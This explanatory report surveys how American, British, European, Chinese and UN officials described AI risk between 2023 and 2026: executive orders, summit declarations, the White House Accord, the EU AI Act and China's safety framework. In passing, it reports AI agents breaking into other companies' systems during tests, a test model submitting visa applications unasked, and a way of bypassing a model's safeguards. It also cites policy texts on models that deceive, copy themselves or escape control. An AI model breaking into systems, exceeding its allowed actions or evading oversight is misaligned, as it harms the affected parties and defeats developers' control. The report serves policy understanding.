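American officials have named much the same security dangers from AI since 2023, chiefly cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. They have disagreed about whether AI might escape human control, whether discrimination and misinformation should also count as dangers, and whether the law should require companies to guard against any of these dangers. None of the main presidential orders on AI from these years mentions human extinction.

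### The Senate hearing and Biden's order

On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of software imitating his voice as it read a speech that ChatGPT had written. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud as dangers. He also quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs rather than extinction.

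Altman put the responsibility on developers. He wanted a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability after tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senators including Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea of a licensing agency, but Congress never created one.

President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks* (Groll and Vasquez, 2023) described it as an attempt to use AI's abilities while protecting Americans from its potential risks. The order covered many harms, including fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition. It singled out three dangers from the most capable models: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,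 enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Under the order, companies that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies did not need permission to release a model. California later adopted the same computing threshold in SB 53.

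Biden's officials also wanted the United States to be ahead of other countries in AI. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum on AI whose first stated aim was that the United States should lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI.

### The turn of 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within days of returning to office in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called the order "dangerous" because it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI development, and presented repealing the rules as the remedy. Trump's replacement order made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance".

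Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned of excessive regulation, ideological censorship and authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and military power. He also told his audience to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, since the rules may protect it from competitors. He did not mention loss of control or extinction, though he acknowledged that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

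In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had set up the institute to test models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also became responsible for looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that would burden American companies.

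Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a similar mixture. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a list of nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The plan, whose full title begins with *Winning the Race*, told officials to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidelines on AI risk. It also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and weapons, and called for the renamed centre to evaluate them.

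The plan recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, since their makers often can't explain a particular output. Its stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. It did not suggest that people might lose control of them altogether.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Because no federal law covered frontier models, their developers' main legal duties came from state laws such as SB 53.

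### The order of June 2026

Trump signed a narrower and more practical order on June 2, 2026, after his advisers fought over it. David Sacks led the attempts to stop it, and Trump withdrew it at the last minute in late May. Transformer reports that his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then revived it. A draft included a request for access to new models 90 days before publication, and the final version cut that to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

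Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, federal agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

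The order covers cyberattacks but no other large-scale harm, such as biological weapons or loss of control. It requires agencies to strengthen their own defences and prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It places no duties on developers, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

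Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House, still called the order a mistake because he thought it laid the groundwork for licensing. He also objected that the administration was keeping the details of a "voluntary" system secret. Another policy analyst, Dave Kasten, found the 30 days reasonable but saw a gap, because Anthropic had released its Mythos model to its own staff about a month before the government knew it existed.

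Kasten's point has become more important since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Government access in the last month before a release would not have prevented the break-in.

### The export-control directive

In a letter to Anthropic on June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the company first obtained a licence. The letter came ten days after the order, which included a provision against reading it as a licensing scheme. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from citizens at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

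The letter did not explain the danger in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen this technique reveal a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

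The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. The harm was therefore misuse by foreign powers, and the letter made the developer responsible for preventing it. Mayer Brown thinks there is public evidence for the risk but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. The department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet does not count as an export.

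Commerce relaxed the directive on June 26, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and ended it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Also on June 26, just after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, another AI developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said it had given officials the partners' names, and it called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider access.

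In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, lawyers contrast the directive with the administration's "hands off" approach. In May 2025 the department that issued the directive had announced that it would rescind Biden's export rule for AI because it would have "stifled American innovation". The lawyers also mention speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If it was, the directive is weaker evidence of what officials thought about the danger.

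The Biden administration never took comparable action against a model already on sale. The episode also shows that, without a law written for frontier models, officials can ask companies to cooperate or use an emergency power in a private letter with no published standard. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### What Trump said in September

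On September 10, 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a reporter asked Trump whether he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he had no concerns, Știrile ProTV reports. He worried instead that the United States would end up in a very bad position if it didn't win the AI race, and he thought it was about a year ahead of China.

He went further after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and in Ireland blamed "negative forces" for claims about things he said would not happen. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to WYSO. In these remarks he treats a Chinese victory as the danger, faults those who raise the alarm, and presents staying ahead as the remedy.

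Trump summed up the case for racing as "whoever wins AI, wins". This is true only if the winner stays in control of the AI, which Coxon and Amodei doubt. Trump gave no reason to think they are wrong, so his remarks are evidence of his policy but add nothing to the argument about the risk.

His claim about existing powers is stronger. The June directive showed that the government can take a model off the market within hours. Criminal law is less useful against the incidents that prompted the warnings, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally. It fits a criminal who uses an AI agent much better than an agent that breaks in during a test without being told to.

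Other officials shared the president's priorities. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council on September 23 that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The United States and China agreed that week to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump seemed reluctant to do even that. He asked why he would want to do anything when the United States was leading.

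### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also came to the White House that day, but neither company is among the six.

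The accord commits each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
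3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Trump signed the accord 15 days after writing that AI needed no guardrail except himself. Its wording on unintended hacking matters most here because it concerns what a model does against its developer's wishes. The accord therefore covers an early form of loss of control, although it doesn't use that term.

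These positions are compatible, since break-ins are worth preventing even if extinction is far-fetched. But many people who fear extinction see such break-ins as early signs of the same problem, whereas the accord treats them as ordinary faults that audits can catch.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no standard testing method, so companies can choose their own auditors and methods. The accord's four layers also do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord "a start", while Sacks credits Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

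The promises could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that regulators or private parties could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it broke its public commitments. Securities regulators could act if a listed company had misled investors in this way. Courts and insurers may also come to treat the four layers as the standard for a reasonable developer, even one that never signed. But all of this would probably happen after something had gone wrong, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company beforehand.

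### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older name came into use. The full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, includes the phrase "limitless opportunities" but names no risks. At the United Nations a week earlier, Trump had given another reason, that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's growing unpopularity.

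Federal documents now use the name "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, but the legal meaning has not changed. US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The new name therefore also applies to a program that suggests films.

This makes official statements harder to compare with the wider debate about risk, where the word still refers to a future system. The word had also mostly appeared in warnings, but the order uses it for a technology the government wants to promote.

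The order binds only the executive branch and has no penalties, although Trump wrote on October 8 that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY". The order's most important clause may be the one that gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to send him a draft legal definition of the new term. Only Congress can change the definition in law, and doing so could change which products existing AI laws cover.

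### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force to coordinate federal efforts. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he put American leadership first and then the protection of Americans' interests. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him giving the administration's view of the danger: "The risk of not being first is high."

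The force's reported charter places more emphasis on safety than either man's remarks suggest. According to Hindustan Times, the force will study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The force's report must also cover civil liberties and the possible consequences of too much regulation.

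The members adopted the charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest any federal text of 2026 comes to naming loss of control as a separate subject. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

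The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", though they have little power to enforce this for now. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice-chairs, is to build a system for reporting incidents, but no federal law requires laboratories to use it. California already requires such reports under SB 53.

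The Democratic representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer made a similar criticism. Trahan said that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Its founding memorandum, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), focuses on the danger of misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other crimes. The task force must also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

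### The division in Congress

Proposals from members of Congress range from voluntary action to a ban, and the split does not simply follow party lines. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to hire government-licensed auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were good enough, which goes further than checking that the company follows its own plan. The draft gave nobody the power to enforce the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told the publication Transformer that the final bill would.

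In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. This divided people who wanted stricter rules. Some thought a federal system of audits justified blocking state laws, while several AI safety groups opposed the bill. House Democrats did not want to give the Republicans a success before the elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. In July Obernolte and Trahan announced plans for the FRONTIER Act, which would create a regulatory framework for the deployment of advanced models.

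In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which depends on auditors being able to tell whether a company's precautions are adequate. Despite its name, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would suspend development of very advanced AI only until the federal government sets safety rules. The bill's title uses "superintelligence" in the older sense, so Congress and the White House now use almost the same word for different things.

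Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium on September 13. He argued that China would overtake the United States, that this would threaten every American, and that companies should therefore take the lead in making AI safer. His argument is strongest against a long pause that binds only American companies. Trump has estimated that the United States leads by one year. If that is right, a pause of a few months would shrink the lead without ending it. An agreement that also bound China would avoid the problem. Johnson applied the same reasoning to an emergency session to regulate AI, but audits and incident reports need not delay American companies by anything close to a year.

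The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* cites a Reuters report that Democrats are preparing bills on electricity costs from data centres, independent safety assessments of advanced AI, and companies' liability for harm their products cause. Only the safety assessments are mainly about large-scale risk, and the list does not include a ban on superintelligence. Trump wrote on November 6 that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings. He can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

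### From safety to competition?

On the four questions, American officials' views divide less neatly by administration than a common summary of this history suggests, which is that officials cared about safety under Biden and about competition under Trump.

| Text or speech | Harms named | Loss of control or extinction | Who has to act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs | Loss of control | Developers and agencies | Compulsory reports to the government |
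| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Excessive regulation, censorship, authoritarian misuse | Neither | Governments | Fewer rules |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, losing the race | Neither, but recommends research on control | Agencies | Faster development, government testing |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Neither | Agencies, and developers who volunteer | Better defences, early access, prosecution |
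| Export directive, June 2026 | Use by foreign military intelligence | Neither | Anthropic | A licence |
| Trump's remarks, September 2026 | Losing to China | Extinction, which he dismissed | The United States | Staying ahead |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Loss of control, in part | Companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Threats to infrastructure, biological threats, failures of "model control" | Loss of control, in part | The task force and companies | A study, perhaps compulsory reporting |

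The summary fits the first half of 2025 well. Trump revoked the main safety order, Vance mocked worries about safety, and the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from an institute's name. The summary fits the years before and after less well. Biden's officials also wanted to beat China, and from 2022 they restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Trump's officials continued to name weapons and cyberattacks as risks, but dropped discrimination and disinformation, which conservatives had come to associate with censorship.

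The government's response to AI risk changed more from Biden to Trump than the dangers officials listed did. Biden required companies to report their safety tests to the government, while Trump has mostly asked them to do so voluntarily. The major exception is the June directive, which was harsher than anything in Biden's order.

Since the summer of 2026, official texts have returned to some of their earlier emphasis on safety. The administration, which at first called compulsory reports onerous, is now studying whether to require some. The most likely reason is that the danger became visible, first when new models proved very good at finding software flaws and then when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Public opinion may also have contributed, since 71% of Americans in a September poll wanted stricter guardrails and an election was weeks away.

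The president's speeches still suggest that the government sees no serious danger except China, but the accord he signed and the force he created both treat AI systems that act outside their developers' control as a problem for companies and officials to solve.

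## How other governments and world summits describe the risk

Governments have held four world summits on AI since 2023. At the first, 28 countries and the European Union warned of catastrophic harm. At the fourth, in February 2026, 87 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Over the same period, the EU added the risk of losing control of AI to its guidance for AI companies, and Chinese officials began to discuss that risk more openly, so the summit texts are a poor guide to what governments fear.

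### The four summit texts

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States and China took part. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the most capable models have potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The participants worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and did not mention extinction. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. Their own commitments were looser, mainly to study the risks together and to write policies that could differ by country.

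At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU used a milder word, "severe", but described the danger more precisely. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

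The ministers planned to work with companies and scientists to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the ministers' list.

The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its final statement contains no thresholds. Signatories of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement named only one risk from AI, which was to "information integrity". They wrote at greater length about energy use, jobs, market concentration and poorer countries' access to AI. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not repeat the warnings made there. China signed, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

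The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's statement, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in his Paris speech, while the British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a deliberate shift from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion. At Bletchley in 2023, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also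 endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", and the short declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

| Summit | Who signed | Harms named | Loss of control or extinction | Who has to act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Loss of control | Everyone, but especially frontier developers | Testing, transparency, shared research |
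| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight | Loss of control | Governments and developers | Risk thresholds, outside evaluations |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | Harm to information integrity | Neither | Nobody in particular | Wider access, transparency, study of effects on jobs |
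| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China | None, only "security aspects" | Neither | Industry and governments | Voluntary measures, shared tools |

The language weakened as the hosts' priorities and the American government changed. By 2025 the American government regarded much talk of AI safety as a pretext for regulation. The need for more countries to agree can't be the whole explanation. The United States and China had both agreed to the word "catastrophic" in 2023, and all of the 28 countries at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye later joined dozens of others in accepting the New Delhi text, which contains no warning.

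The scientific evidence had not become more reassuring. The ministers in Seoul said they looked forward to the next edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Paris and New Delhi texts don't mention the report, although an edition came out shortly before each summit. The New Delhi declaration came five months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it can't reflect governments' reactions to the incidents of 2026.

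### Britain: from safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, discussed the risk of extinction from AI in a speech on October 26, 2023, a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit. He cited the one-sentence statement by scientists and company heads and said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this at the time. He also refused to rush into regulation, arguing that a government can't write sensible laws for something it doesn't yet understand. His main remedy was the AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models.

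Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The British institute mainly gave up work on social harms, although its new name suggests that Britain had stopped worrying about runaway AI. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on aligning AI with human intentions, which suggests that its concerns still went beyond criminals and hostile states. The Trump administration also removed "safety" from the name of the US institute that year but kept the tests for dangerous capabilities. In both countries, officials found it easier to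 defend work on extreme risks when they called it security.

Britain's position on summit texts is harder to follow. It declined to sign the summit statement in Paris, partly because of national security, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which refers to the security of AI systems but not to national security. British ministers may have wanted to stay aligned with the United States both times.

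### The European Union's "systemic risk"

European leaders also spoke of extinction in 2023. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement to the European Parliament. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, doesn't use the word. It regulates "systemic risk" instead, and the definition has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
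2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the many products and services that companies build on a model.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European rules for systemic risk but doesn't count as a frontier model in California.

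This definition is broader and vaguer than the American ones. It has no minimum number of deaths, and damage to fundamental rights can qualify even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't mention loss of control, but recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, repeats Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital also lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination and disinformation. The law therefore keeps wording that the later summits dropped, although a recital only helps to interpret a law and creates no duty by itself.

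Companies that sign the safety chapter of a July 2025 code of practice agree to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the code, loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents, so a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way of complying.

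The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US export-control letter to Anthropic had a similar effect, but it came without a published standard that companies could read in advance, as they can with the European law.

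The law excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, which is a weakness because the best-known incidents occurred at that stage. A company whose agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, could argue that the law did not yet apply. The Commission could answer that developers have to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life.

### China: development first, under control

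Chinese officials openly give priority to development. On September 14, 2026, the national standards committee TC260 published a new edition of its main guidance on AI risk, under the direction of the country's internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives development and safety equal weight but calls the promotion of innovation the first priority. At a press conference in November, the planning agency reported more than 56,000 smart factories and promised to spread AI further through manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, according to IT之家's *国家发改委*.

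The same framework warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond human foresight and control. No American presidential order of these years contains a comparable warning. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. In the first edition, in 2024, the committee had already raised the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control.

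Chinese regulators have also begun writing rules on this risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents in May 2026. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final decision. China is preparing a mandatory national standard for agents. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

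Framework 3.0 treats agents rather like employees. According to the Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve its riskiest actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when it goes out of service. These are sensible precautions against the kind of break-in that happened in 2026, but they would do less against a system capable of deceiving the person who approves its actions.

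Companies are mainly responsible and have to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, while the government sets rules and standards and checks the results. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the framework lists many more risks than a Western reader might expect. Besides weapons and loss of control, according to OhmyNews, it includes content that endangers the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the habit of reading only what algorithms recommend. It also classes supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk. A Chinese official who promises AI safety may therefore be thinking of the stability of the state or the supply of chips as much as a model escaping human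 control.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made that priority clear in an essay on September 13, 2026. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告* lists his six threats in order: political security, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign domination of the technology, strain on how the state governs society, and changes in warfare. He feared above all that hostile forces would spread political rumours with fake recordings and floods of generated text. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to Chinese networks.

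That week China's foreign ministry rejected "fear-mongering" by American company leaders, in remarks that Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* repeats with approval. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun also called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This apparent contradiction disappears if the ministry's real objection was to what the Americans proposed. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* describes the ministry's anger at Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI down while keeping China behind.

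### The Qiushi essay

The strongest warning in an official Chinese publication appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. A shortened web version followed on November 27 as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay is signed Qing Yuan, who states in its only sentence on the subject that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion (very fast, runaway recursive self-improvement), and that this could even threaten human survival.

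The author introduces this as the more alarming part of a long list, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power networks, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The essay then discusses inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

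According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* guides party officials on how to think about policy, so its editors are unlikely to have printed a sentence about human survival carelessly. However, some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

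The full *Qiushi* essay calls for safety limits that must never be crossed, warning systems and AI that always stays under human control, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Because rival powers distrust each other, it proposes that international cooperation begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust, but it is a very slow answer to a danger that, by the essay's own account, has already begun to appear. The essay also criticises countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, plainly meaning the United States above all.

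The Chinese government's practical plans are more modest than the essay's language. On November 3 the planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, from data and computing power to algorithms. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They will also get transition periods, as well as "sandboxes" where they can try out products under lighter rules. Wang Ruomeng, the official who presented the plans, said that no company or country could solve the problem of AI safety alone.

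A standard for the whole life cycle could cover a model during training and testing, before any customer uses it. OpenAI's agents escaped during that period. Officials have not yet written the Chinese standard, so it is not known whether it will cover this period.

### The United Nations

In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He also asked for a new UN body to help govern AI.

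The member states have been more cautious than he was. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, which the United States drafted and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, covers only non-military uses. It lists discrimination, disinformation, wider gaps between countries, accidents and threats from malicious actors, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. It presents safe AI mainly as a means to economic development. China followed that summer with a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

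In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy. Its reports could give governments outside the main AI powers a description of the risk that doesn't come from the US, China or AI companies, though the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

### Whether governments moved together or apart

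In 2026, governments moved closer to agreement on the danger of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. The White House Accord covers unintended hacking, the European code of practice covers models that people can't shut down, and the Chinese rules cover agents that escape supervision. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, said Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

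Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two largest AI powers, also agreed at their September summit to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so it is unclear whether the guardrails include any concrete commitments.

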